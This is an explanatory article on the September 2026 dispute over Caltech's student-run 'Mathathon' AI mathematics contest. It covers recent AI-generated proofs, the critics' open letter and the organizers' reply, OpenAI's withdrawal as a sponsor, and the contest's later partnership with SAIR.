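# OpenAI's withdrawal from the Caltech Mathathon and the mathematicians' open letter of September 2026

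## AI-generated mathematics before September 2026

The Mathathon is a contest that students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) planned for the weekend of October 9–11, 2026. Teams would have 40 hours to work on unsolved mathematical problems using AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, were going to sponsor it, according to LAist's *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In September, critics published an open letter that asked the organizers to suspend the event and accused AI companies of research misconduct. The letter began at Caltech and had 771 signatories on the day it came out. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship on September 10, and the organizers answered the letter the same day.

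The organizers had justified the contest by listing three AI results in mathematics from the preceding months on their website, Caltech Mathathon (2026): a disproof of a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, the first explicit non-sofic group, and a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. They marked the last result "unverified". Whether it counts as verified depends on how mathematicians come to accept a proof, a process AI has begun to change.

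### How a proof gains acceptance

A proof is a chain of logical steps from known facts to the statement claimed. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but nobody has proved. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* describes how mathematicians usually discuss a discovery in seminars, share it with experts and post it on the site arXiv as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. A journal then asks other specialists to review the paper before publication.

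Much of the real checking is informal. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, posted a short note about non-sofic groups on a personal homepage on August 1, 2026. Before the August 17 version, correspondents had pointed out missing citations, caught a typo and simplified the last step. In that version, titled *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Fournier-Facio (2026) calls such exchanges an essential part of mathematics, possible only when a paper has a named author with an email address. Fournier-Facio was addressing the remark to OpenAI, whose manuscript had prompted the note.

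Proofs can also be checked with Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A person, or increasingly an AI model, rewrites the proof as code, and Lean checks every logical step. The word "sorry" marks a gap to be filled later, so a finished proof has a "sorry" count of zero. A person still needs to check whether the code assumes any earlier theorems without proof and whether the statement it proves matches the announced result.

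A successful Lean check also doesn't show that anybody understands the argument. When the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* predicted that mathematicians would accept it once the code passed, even before anyone fully understood it. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told The Washington Post that a proof nobody understands does not enter the literature. The two views are compatible if "accept" means only "believe to be true", but in the older process mathematicians mostly came to believe a proof and understand it at the same time.

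### How an AI model works on an open problem

These AI systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write, compute and attempt proofs when prompted. The simplest way to use one is to give it the problem and wait. Before it answers, the model generates a long "chain of thought", working text in which it tries approaches and abandons most of them. Some users contribute little more than repeated prompting. The Washington Post reported that Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about network flows and kept prompting it after each failure until it produced a counterexample.

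Others build a harness, software that calls the model many times and keeps track of what it has tried. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes one that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit-distance problem without internet access. After each of the 15 rounds, the software stored partial results, objections and failed attempts and used them to choose what to try next. The run ended with a 22-page draft that had the same central structure as a solution OpenAI's model had already produced.

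It is hard to tell from published successes how often AI systems solve the problems they are given. For its release of ten results on August 1, OpenAI put the cost of the tokens (the units of text by which companies bill model use) at roughly $2,000, which the programmer Simon Willison took to be the price per problem. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without getting a result. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems ten problems that they had solved privately but never published, provided a cleaner measurement in June. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. For seven of the problems, at least one of the four systems tested gave a correct solution, according to Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

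### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie at distance exactly 1. Points spaced evenly in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by using a longer distance on the same grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are such sums in several ways. For example, 25 is both $3^2+4^2$ and $0^2+5^2$, so each point deep inside the grid has twelve others at distance 5. Erdős chose a number with many such representations and shrank the grid until the corresponding distance became 1, which gave $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

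On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found, for infinitely many $n$, arrangements of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs one unit apart, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The company was testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) published a simplified proof that they had checked themselves.

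The proof replaces Erdős's grid with a lattice projected from a space of much higher dimension. The grid points are the numbers $a+bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole. Many richer number systems, called number fields, have integers that form a regular lattice in a space with $f$ complex coordinates, each a copy of the plane. The proof uses fields in which many fractions with a bounded denominator have absolute value 1 in all $f$ coordinates. Shifting the lattice points in a bounded window by one of these numbers moves every point a little way inside the boundary to another point of the window, exactly 1 away in each coordinate. Projecting the window onto one coordinate therefore gives at most $A^f$ points in the plane, with at least about $B^f$ unit distances. An existing construction, the infinite class field tower, supplies fields of ever larger $f$ for which $A$ and $B$ stay fixed and $B$ exceeds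 $A$. The exponent therefore stays at or above $\log B/\log A$, which is greater than 1, however large the point set becomes.

The margin in the simplified proof is only about $6\times10^{-38}$. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Sawin also explained that people had missed the route because the calculation gives Erdős's old bound for any one fixed number field, so there was no sign that changing the field would help.

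Mathematicians differed on how much the result showed. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, though she conceded that nobody had a reason to do so.

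The result is secure. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two earlier theorems, which its authors compared by hand with the original sources. plby posted another formal proof in *Erdos90*. A third package, *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, shows why someone must still read the theorem statement. Its theorem gives more than $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for every constant $C$. This refutes one form of the conjecture but is weaker than OpenAI's bound, which has a fixed $\delta$, and a "sorry" count of zero would not reveal the difference.

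### The non-sofic group

One of the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* was that not every group is sofic, which had been an open question since about 1999. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be carried out one after another, like the moves of a Rubik's cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. The other results included work on sphere packing, error-correcting codes and lattice cryptography. An internal version of a model called Astra generated the arguments. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, 249 pages in all, and that the company posted Lean certificates for all ten results with a "sorry" count of zero, meaning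 that no step was left unproved.

The proof is by contradiction. Its central proposition concerns a group $G$ with two subgroups, $\Gamma$ and $J$, where an operation from $\Gamma$ and one from $J$ give the same result in either order. $G$ and $\Gamma$ must have a form of rigidity called property (T), and certain operations in $G$ must carry $\Gamma$ into itself and $J$ into $\Gamma$. Under these conditions, if $G$ were sofic, finite groups would have to reproduce every finite part of $J$ exactly. Finite groups cannot do this for Thompson's group $V$, a well-known group. The model found a suitable $G$, made of matrices over an algebraic structure called the binary Leavitt algebra, in which $V$ takes the place of $J$, so this $G$ is not sofic.

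The proposition builds on papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom from 2016 and 2019. On August 3, OpenAI withdrew its claim that there had been no progress on the main result for a decade. Fournier-Facio thinks experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the proposition but might never have thought to state it. Specialists treat the result as established and are now extending it. Fournier-Facio built an example without the Leavitt algebra on the day of the announcement, and Kun and Thom had released a more robust construction by August 7. In October, Sandhu and Thom credited OpenAI with the first proof and added a new class of examples in *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026).

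### The six-sphere

The six-sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin of seven-dimensional space. A complex structure on it is a way of covering it with patches, each with three complex numbers as coordinates, so that the change of coordinates between overlapping patches is smooth in the sense of complex calculus. The ordinary two-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, and by the early 1950s mathematicians had shown that no other sphere does, except possibly the six-sphere. That case, known as the Hopf problem, remained unsolved.

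Alpöge announced a solution of the Hopf problem in a tweet on August 23, with a manuscript that Claude had written. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, complained to Quanta Magazine that it was poorly written. The manuscript also contradicted a result that had stood for almost 30 years, and earlier proposed solutions, in both directions, had turned out to be unsound. The organizers reasonably labeled the solution "unverified".

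On October 1, Engel (2026), in *Complex structures on $S^6$*, gave a self-contained proof that the six-sphere has a complex structure. Engel drafted the proof with ChatGPT's help and checked it independently. The construction places a complex torus, a four-dimensional relative of the surface of a doughnut, over all but three points of an ordinary sphere. At those three points the torus degenerates, and Engel fills in the gaps by hand, two of them with a twist. The twists ensure that every loop in the resulting space can shrink to a point and that the space has the same homology, roughly the same count of holes, as the six-sphere. In six dimensions, these properties imply that the space is the six-sphere. nLab's *6-sphere* also records a claim by Boris Alexeev of a Lean verification. *Yet Another Family of Complex Structures on $S^6$* (2026) adds a second family of examples, mentions that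 a computer search by Engel found at least seventeen more, and attributes part of the long delay in solving the problem to a gap in the earlier literature.

Still, 39 days passed between the tweet and Engel's paper. For the unit-distance result OpenAI had lined up outside mathematicians before it announced anything.

### The Leiden Declaration

Some of the nine mathematicians who checked the unit-distance proof had misgivings about taking part. Wood observed that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work. Victor Wang asked whether the number theorists whose published papers the model had probably drawn on ever expected a company to gain publicity, and perhaps money, from them. Two weeks later, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) stated such concerns more broadly.

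The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025 with about 60 participants. A working group of 16 researchers from 15 universities, including historians and philosophers, drafted the text over eight months and published it on June 2, 2026. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's worldwide body, endorsed it, and the Edinburgh Mathematical Society welcomed it in a 2026 text of the same title.

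The working group asked mathematicians to disclose every AI tool they use, take sole responsibility for the correctness of what they publish, and actively search for the earlier work behind an AI-generated argument. It did not ask them to give up AI. It said professional bodies should insist on peer-reviewed publication, which press releases and blog posts cannot replace, and oppose the use of papers as training data without consent. It also wanted public laboratories independent of industry, and regulation of the industry. For a student contest with corporate sponsors, the most relevant line is probably the advice to "only enter into external partnerships which respect the values articulated in this Declaration". The text names no company and sets no criteria for partners, so the advice leaves a good deal to judgment.

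OpenAI openly disagreed with the working group's position that credit belongs to humans and never to automated systems. In its August release, it expressed respect for the signers and accepted responsibility for the correctness of its ten proofs, but argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced.

The Declaration had more than 2,300 signatures by mid-June and more than 3,000 by the end of August. By then the argument was turning from principles to particular companies. On September 8, two days before OpenAI left the Mathathon, *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reported "troubling questions" about how the company had obtained a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

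## The Mathathon: how the contest was designed and paid for

While this argument grew, a group of undergraduates was planning the Mathathon, according to Learning Curve's podcast episode *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, reports that many of the organizers were undergraduates and that they had never run an event of this size.

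The organizers presented the contest on the application page as a place for young mathematicians to practice using AI responsibly, in ways that add to human understanding of mathematics. They made a bolder pitch on the front page of their website, Caltech Mathathon, inviting "the top math talent worldwide" to help answer how much AI can shorten the path from an idea to a peer-reviewed paper, and what role a mathematician has when AI can solve conjectures faster.

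The organizers could not have learned much about the first question from the contest, because measuring a speed-up requires a comparison with people working without AI, and every team was going to have it. The rules also did not require teams to post their results on arXiv, as the critics pointed out in the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), so some results might never have moved towards publication. The format suited the second question better, because teams would have to explain their results to mathematicians in person. This requirement suggests that the organizers still saw understanding a proof as a job for people, even when AI had found it.

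### From application to second prize

The organizers planned to choose a hundred teams from the applicants, bring them to Caltech and give them the most capable AI models available. Each team would have 40 hours to solve open conjectures and, more ambitiously, to "build new mathematical theories".

The teams would then defend their work, much as doctoral candidates do in an oral examination. Leading mathematicians would question them and judge how well they understood what they had produced. At 20 minutes per team, a hundred defenses would take more than 33 hours. If the 40 hours of work had begun at 6 p.m. on Friday, they would have ended at 10 a.m. on Sunday, so the judges would have needed to split into several panels or hear only some of the teams.

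The organizers planned to award the first prizes at the event, to the most promising and best-explained results, and a second round after mathematicians had had time to verify the work. 凤凰网 describes the second round as a stage to which only a certain number of teams would advance. The website mentions no limit on teams and seems to describe a later set of awards.

Splitting the prizes this way made sense because a defense and a verification catch different problems. A good examiner can find out within minutes that a team cannot explain its own argument. But a team can understand its argument and still miss an error that may take specialists weeks to find. The six-sphere result, for example, went more than five weeks without an independent proof. So a team could have won a prize on Sunday for a proof that later turned out to be wrong. The front page set no date for the second round and left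 the checking to "the math community", without naming anyone who had agreed to do it.

### How the dates and the budget changed

On September 1, the website gave the dates as October 9–11 and promised "$1M+" in AI credits, meaning prepaid use of companies' models. Anthropic was listed first among the supporters, and OpenAI was not listed. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which critics published on September 9, gave October 30 as the starting date and said that Anthropic and OpenAI would supply $2 million in credits. The organizers had apparently postponed the contest by three weeks and found a second large donor of credits.

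OpenAI therefore probably joined in the first nine days of September, and withdrew on the 10th. No source establishes the exact day it joined. The company may have agreed earlier, before the students added its name to the website.

The sums fit this reading. The critics mentioned $20,000 in credits, and 凤凰网 gives the same figure for the amount contestants could spend during the 40 hours. This must be an amount per team, since a hundred teams at $20,000 each is exactly $2 million. OpenAI's share was still unclear on the day it withdrew. At the reported figure of $10,000 per team, it would be $1 million, or half the total. The other half matches what the website had promised before OpenAI's name was attached to the event.

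These figures are what a customer would pay for the credits. Donating them costs a company only what it spends on running the models, which is less if it normally sells access at a profit.

### What $20,000 buys

If a model costs $25 per million tokens of output, $20,000 buys 800 million tokens, ignoring the separate charge for input text. To use them all in 40 hours, a team would have to generate about 5,600 tokens per second. If one copy of the model produces 50 tokens per second, the team would need about 110 copies running continuously.

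A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the output would be about 600 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for all 40 hours would read 600,000, or one word in a thousand. Most of the text would be abandoned attempts that nobody needs to read, but a team that wanted to spend its whole budget would need software to run the copies of the model and pick out the few arguments worth a person's time. A more expensive model, or one that had to reread long drafts, would produce less text for the same money.

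Willison inferred that OpenAI spent about $2,000 per problem on its August results. At that rate, each team could have afforded ten attempts, with no guarantee that any would succeed.

The budget was generous enough that money would rarely have limited a team over a single weekend. Team members were more likely to run short of time to understand what the models produced, and the defense was meant to test that understanding.

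### The other backers

On September 1, the Caltech Mathathon website listed ten supporters, including Anthropic, the venture capital firm 8VC and the AI coding company Cognition. Another was expMath, a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, that aims to speed up progress in pure mathematics with AI. The other six were Conway, Oratomic, dmodel, Normal, Extraordinary and Conjectures.io. The website did not list what each supporter was contributing. The list later changed, and the contest later appeared under the name "Caltech x SAIR Mathathon".

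The organizers said that sponsors had no say in their decisions, and nothing known about the rules contradicts this. But the sponsors still had some influence through their donations. Anthropic's credits pay for Claude and OpenAI's credits pay for its own models, so the donations largely determined which systems the teams would use.

### Whether it was the first of its kind

The organizers advertised the Mathathon as "the first hackathon ever devoted to research level mathematics". A hackathon is an event, usually held over a weekend, where teams of programmers try to build something quickly. A small online "mathathon" had already taken place in 2018. It lacked the scale and corporate money of the Caltech plan, but it still counts against the organizers' claim to be first.

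There was also a more recent precedent for spending a weekend on research-level problems. The research group Epoch AI held its *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* in Berkeley on May 17–18, 2025, with travel stipends for participants and a panel of judges that included Sergei Gukov, a professor at Caltech. According to the symposium's announcement, participants worked on problems that they hoped AI would be unable to solve for the foreseeable future, whereas the Caltech teams would be using AI to solve problems that people had been unable to solve. The Mathathon's organizers could more easily have defended a claim to the first large in-person contest to use AI in this way.

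## The open letter and the organizers' response

Opposition to the contest probably began with Tasmin Chu, Benjamin Reynolds, Dylan King and Zachary Glaser, all Caltech PhD students. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* has no named author, but its signatures appear in chronological order, and theirs are the first four. Chu also directed a Caltech program that taught local high school students how to prove things, and spent two terms preparing it, according to Caltech Magazine's *Summer of Math Shows Local High Schoolers How to Think Like Mathematicians*. Many of the contest's organizers were undergraduates, so the dispute began largely between students on one campus.

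### Who signed

Anyone in the Caltech community could sign the letter, whatever their field, including undergraduates and staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech manages for NASA. Signatories from outside Caltech had to be mathematical researchers at PhD level or above. The contest's organizers were also eligible.

"771 mathematicians" is therefore an inexact description of the people who had signed by the day of publication. Most of them may well have been mathematicians, but the total doesn't show how many were. The count probably did not grow several times larger afterwards, because a Learning Curve episode released on or after November 20 still referred to "hundreds of mathematicians."

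凤凰网 attributed the letter to current and former Caltech mathematicians, which fits the letter's origin better than its wider support. Nine of the first 35 signers were at Caltech (eight PhD students and one professor, Antoine Song), and all nine were among the first twelve. Seventeen of the 35 were professors or led research groups or institutes, in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Lebanon.

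The best known signatory is Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner and a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, who signed 34th. His signature shows that the objections had reached the top of the profession, though he may not have known much about the plans for the student contest.

Mathematicians could admire AI models' proofs and still object to how companies announced them, or to a contest designed to produce more of them in a weekend. Fournier-Facio, who had built on OpenAI's non-sofic group the day the company announced it, was the 23rd to sign the letter. The 13th was Roman Sauer of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. A month later, OpenAI released a much larger batch of results, including two proofs that used a technique from Sauer's papers. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses on the blog Proofs and Prompts,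 Sauer called those proofs "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

### When the letter appeared

The blog Proofs and Prompts received the text of the letter on September 8 and posted it on September 10, the same day as the organizers' response. 凤凰网, relaying Business Insider, says the letter was published on Wednesday, September 9. These dates don't conflict, since a letter can circulate for signatures before it is published, and a blog can post it afterward. The 771 names on the first day suggest that this one did circulate beforehand.

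The order of events matters because another dispute involving OpenAI arose that week. On September 8, the company announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had just published work on the same problem, suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from his conversations with its chatbot. 凤凰网 covered this dispute and the letter together, so a reader could easily mistake the letter for a response to the dispute.

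The text does not support that reading. The critics did not mention Navier–Stokes or any particular theorem. When they accused AI companies of research misconduct, they linked to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, about the ten results that OpenAI released at the start of August. They probably finished the letter before the newer dispute began, though the dispute may have brought it more readers and signatures.

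The magazine's headline attributed the accusation against OpenAI to experts. The critics made the accusation themselves and broadened it to "AI companies" in general, which in a letter about this contest would naturally include Anthropic.

### What the critics demanded

Before going public, members of the Caltech and mathematical communities had taken their concerns to the organizers, and some signatories had suggested ways to restructure the event. The signatories called the replies "inadequate and unacceptable" and gave this as their reason for opposing the contest outright.

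The mathematicians first called on the organizers to suspend the Mathathon, and three sentences later asked them to "give up this harmful enterprise entirely". The second demand went further, because a suspended event could still have been held in the spring under changed rules.

The critics did not describe the alternatives they had offered or how the organizers had answered. This omission matters because the organizers could have refused anything from a modest change, such as requiring teams to post their proofs, to a proposal that would have eliminated most of the contest. Most of the 771 signatories probably knew no more about this than other readers, because only "some of us" had made the offers. They could check the description of the contest against its website, but they had to trust the account of the talks.

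The signatories called only on the organizers, many of them undergraduates, to act. Although they devoted much of the letter to the conduct of AI companies, they did not ask Anthropic or OpenAI to withdraw their credits, announce results differently or pay the people who check those results. They also asked nothing of Caltech's administration. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship the next day, although the signatories had not asked it to.

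### Two arguments in one letter

In the first half of the letter, the critics argued that AI companies use research mathematics as advertising and race each other to claim well-known conjectures. They wrote that mathematicians, besides proving theorems, explain their methods at talks and conferences, train students, and take care not to publish a result ahead of colleagues who are known to be close to proving it. They said the companies had taken the prestige of new theorems without doing this other work, and had left mathematicians to verify, explain and sometimes refute the results without pay or credit.

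The second half is about the contest. The critics predicted that teams would quickly produce AI-generated mathematics, which other people would spend the following weeks and months checking. They also predicted that the companies would take credit for the students' effort, and that mathematicians already working on the same problems might have to abandon their projects, even if their approaches would have taught the field something new.

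The claim that the Mathathon would make the existing problem worse connects the two halves, but either half could be true without the other. Even if the companies had behaved exactly as the critics described, the contest might have done no harm if teams checked their own proofs, credited earlier work and published nothing they couldn't explain. A hundred teams using freely available models on university computers could also have produced many hasty proofs for others to sort through, even if the companies had done nothing wrong. Evidence about OpenAI's conduct in August therefore can't settle whether the students should have called off their event, and a well-run contest wouldn't have shown that OpenAI had acted properly.

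The critics ended with a list of five concerns about the contest's wider effects:

- The contest would add to the companies' race and produce "slop mathematics", hastily made AI-generated results that undergraduates might lack the expertise to check.
- Sponsorship would give AI companies more financial and social leverage over mathematics, although their goals are not necessarily those of science.
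- Forty hours is too short a time to understand, solve and communicate a research problem.
- The website spread misinformation about research by asking what role a mathematician has "when AI can solve conjectures faster".
- Taking part in an event so closely tied to Anthropic and OpenAI could damage the reputations of mathematicians at the very start of their careers.

This list omits two objections from the body of the letter. The critics warned of the danger to people already working on the same problems, and they saw no reasonable future in which every research mathematician receives $20,000 in AI credits to prove a result.

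Most of the listed concerns had a possible fix. The organizers could have found another source of computing power, which would have dealt with the second concern and much of the fifth. They could have rewritten a sentence on the website, given teams longer, and required them to post their work and have a specialist check it before announcing anything. The list alone therefore supports changing the Mathathon more than abandoning it. The critics' case for abandoning it also depended on the failed private talks, which outsiders can't examine.

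Under the third concern, though, the mathematicians claimed that producing AI-generated mathematics on an industrial scale and a very short schedule adds no value to the community. No change of sponsor would answer this claim. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to oppose almost any contest of this kind. Someone who thinks a correct proof has some value however it was produced will probably reject it, and will find the letter's other concerns much easier to satisfy.

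The critics also did not address the oral defense or the delayed second round of prizes, both of which the Caltech Mathathon website had announced by September 1. The defense bears directly on the complaint that participants would not understand what they produced, and the letter would have been stronger if it had explained why the critics thought the defense inadequate. The second round helps the critics' case more than it hurts it, because the organizers' schedule relied on the community to do the checking, which the critics called an unpaid burden.

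### The organizers' answer

The organizers replied on September 10 in *A response from Mathathon*. In the passage that 凤凰网 carried in Chinese from Business Insider's report, they said they had not meant to cause such a storm. They argued that events like the Mathathon encourage young people to stay enthusiastic about mathematics, use modern tools to spark their interest, and help them stay hopeful in a confusing time. They also mentioned their inexperience and said they were grateful for all the feedback.

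The organizers did not concede that the contest was a bad idea. Their reply most directly addresses the letter's fifth concern, the treatment of young mathematicians. The critics worried that a link to the AI companies could harm participants' reputations, while the organizers worried that young people might not stay in mathematics. The same student could face both risks. The organizers' appeal to enthusiasm does not address who would check the proofs.

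The contest's rules addressed the criticism more substantially. According to 凤凰网, teams that advanced to the second stage would receive more AI credits and six months to continue their research, or until about the end of April 2027 if counted from the weekend of October 30. The contest website's front page mentioned neither provision on September 1. The organizers may have added them later or left them off the page. 凤凰网 described the second stage as part of the contest's design, not as a concession, and reported no rule changes in response to the letter.

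With this stage included, the complaint about forty hours is much weaker for the teams that advanced, since they would have had time to find their own mistakes and learn the literature around their problem. It still applies to the other teams, who would have gone home on Sunday with AI-written arguments, no promise of further credits to help check them, and the same freedom as everyone else to post them online.

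## OpenAI's withdrawal, the reaction at Caltech and what became of the event

OpenAI left the contest on Thursday, September 10, the day the organizers published their reply. Dan Roberts, a research lead at the company, announced the decision in a post on X. *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'* (McKay, 2026), an article on the technology site Gizmodo, quoted the post. Roberts cited "concerns raised by members of the mathematics community" as the reason for leaving. He acknowledged that the rapid progress of AI in mathematics "is disruptive" and wrote that OpenAI wanted to engage more with mathematicians about how to integrate the technology and communicate its impacts.

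### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI withdrew its money but did little else that its critics could count as a concession. It could not suspend the contest, which belonged to the students. Neither McKay nor 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI accepted the accusation of research misconduct.

Calling the progress disruptive, as Roberts did, is compatible with rejecting that accusation entirely, because a new technology can disrupt a field even if the companies behind it behave well. McKay noticed this too, and contrasted OpenAI's "disruptive" with the mathematicians' "destructive".

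Roberts came closest to agreeing with the critics about communication. They had complained that AI companies communicated their results poorly, and he named communication as something to work on with mathematicians. But he wrote about communicating the technology's impacts, while the critics mainly wanted companies to explain their proofs and methods.

The withdrawal also did little to slow the production of AI-generated mathematics, because OpenAI continued its own research. On September 21, the company announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it had started training a new internal model on August 28, and that the model had since resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. If each of the Mathathon's hundred teams had solved one problem, which was very unlikely, they would have roughly matched that total.

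### Why OpenAI left

OpenAI withdrew on Thursday, citing the concerns of "members of the mathematics community." The obvious explanation is the open letter that critics had published on Wednesday. But the phrase could also refer to Tristan Buckmaster, whose dispute with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes result had become public on Tuesday, or to anyone who had complained to the company privately.

The dates don't show which of these causes led OpenAI to withdraw. The critics were probably collecting signatures before Wednesday, so OpenAI may have known about the letter before the Navier–Stokes dispute began, or only once it came out. A sponsor can drop a small commitment within hours, so the letter could have caused the decision a day later, though with so short a gap the company might already have been considering it. The Fields medallists' declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*,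 is a less likely cause because it came out on September 11 and could have influenced the withdrawal only if OpenAI knew about it in advance.

The letter named both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused "AI companies" in general, yet only OpenAI withdrew. If the letter had been enough to make a sponsor withdraw, Anthropic would have had much the same reason to leave. OpenAI was in a worse position that week because of the Navier–Stokes dispute, in which, according to McKay, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge joined Buckmaster in speculating that OpenAI had used their work. The article that the critics linked to in support of their misconduct charge was also about OpenAI.

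This comparison covers only two companies, and they differed in other ways. Anthropic had backed the contest since at least September 1, whereas OpenAI had probably joined within the previous ten days and had less to undo. Anthropic may also have cared less about the criticism.

Most plausibly, the letter prompted the withdrawal and the Navier–Stokes dispute made OpenAI more willing to act on the letter. Leaving also saved the company the cost of running its models for the contestants and removed its name from an event that hundreds of mathematicians opposed, without requiring it to change how it did or announced its own research.

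### What the other backers did

Anthropic stayed at least at first, and by the evening of September 11 it was the only company still listed as a top sponsor on the contest's website, McKay reported. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Business Insider's request for comment, so Anthropic's decision is harder to interpret than OpenAI's. Anthropic may have judged the contest worth defending, or it may not yet have decided what to do.

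Less is known about the smaller backers. At the start of September, Caltech Mathathon listed DARPA's expMath program as a supporter. Unlike the companies, expMath is a public funder and has no model to advertise. The critics directed their complaints about corporate sponsorship at Anthropic and OpenAI, and an event funded by expMath alone would have avoided most of those complaints.

OpenAI's departure left a hole in the budget. On the day it withdrew, it was unclear what would happen to the credits it had promised, according to 凤凰网. If they made up half the total, the organizers had three options:

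- They could halve each team's credits to $10,000.
- They could keep the budget at $20,000 per team and invite only fifty teams.
- They could find another donor.

On September 11, McKay still gave the amount for each team as $20,000. The organizers had probably not yet revised the plan. They might have found a replacement for OpenAI, but they had had only a day to do so. It is unclear whether anyone later made up OpenAI's share.

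The withdrawal also left the contest with one large AI developer instead of two, which increased that company's influence even though the critics had worried about the leverage that sponsors gain over mathematics. Without OpenAI's credits, teams would probably have done most of their work with Claude unless they paid for another model themselves.

### The reaction at Caltech

Gizmodo presented the story as a feud between OpenAI and mathematicians. A report by the education news organization EdSource, which LAist carried on September 30, focused on Caltech students and the backlash to their event. The EdSource account is closer to how the dispute looked on campus, where it had begun among students.

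Tasmin Chu and the three other PhD students who first signed the open letter had demanded that the organizers cancel the event. OpenAI's withdrawal removed one of the two companies they had objected to, but the contest still had Anthropic's support, a 40-hour limit and no named group of mathematicians to check the proofs.

Antoine Song is the only faculty member known to have signed early, though other professors may have signed later. Professors who did not sign may have supported the contest, disliked the letter's tone, or not wanted to criticize undergraduates in public, so a missing name is weak evidence of anyone's opinion.

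The undergraduates' views are equally hard to count. Undergraduates could sign the letter as well as help run the contest, so the student body did not necessarily divide by age or degree. The organizers took a conciliatory tone but did not promise to suspend the contest, and they did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions the next day.

Caltech as an institution does not appear to have taken a public position on the contest. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* says that "Caltech will begin hosting" it, and the organizers used a Caltech email address. These facts show that the event was closely associated with the university, but not that the administration had approved the sponsors or the rules. Universities routinely let student groups use their rooms and addresses without endorsing everything the groups do.

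On October 7, four weeks after the letter, Caltech (2026) announced in *Caltech and AIM Build AI Platform with Mathematicians for Mathematicians* a tool that it had built with the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM). The tool is meant to organize and synthesize mathematical work "without losing track of the more human aspects" of the process. It was probably not a response to the dispute, since a platform of this kind takes longer than four weeks to build. But it shows that people at Caltech could support AI in mathematics without supporting a weekend race to solve open problems. The critics' objections did not rule out such a tool, since they were mainly about hurried results and the companies that advertise them.

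The two sides seem to have moved closer together by late October. On October 22, Quanta Magazine published an article headlined "In Caltech ‘Mathathon’ saga, AI early adopters and critics find common ground". Both sides had wanted people to understand the mathematics that AI produces from the beginning, but they disagreed about whether a weekend contest could serve that aim.

### The partnership with SAIR

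The contest later gained a new partner, SAIR, and a new name. The notes to Learning Curve's November podcast episode call it the "Caltech x SAIR Mathathon" and link to a page for it on SAIR's competition website.

SAIR, the Foundation for Science and AI Research, aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI and to apply the scientific method to how people design, evaluate and govern AI. In a press release of February 3, 2026, SAIR (2026) said that Terence Tao had co-founded it and that winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal had contributed. Tao, a Fields Medal winner at the University of California, Los Angeles, is one of the best known living mathematicians.

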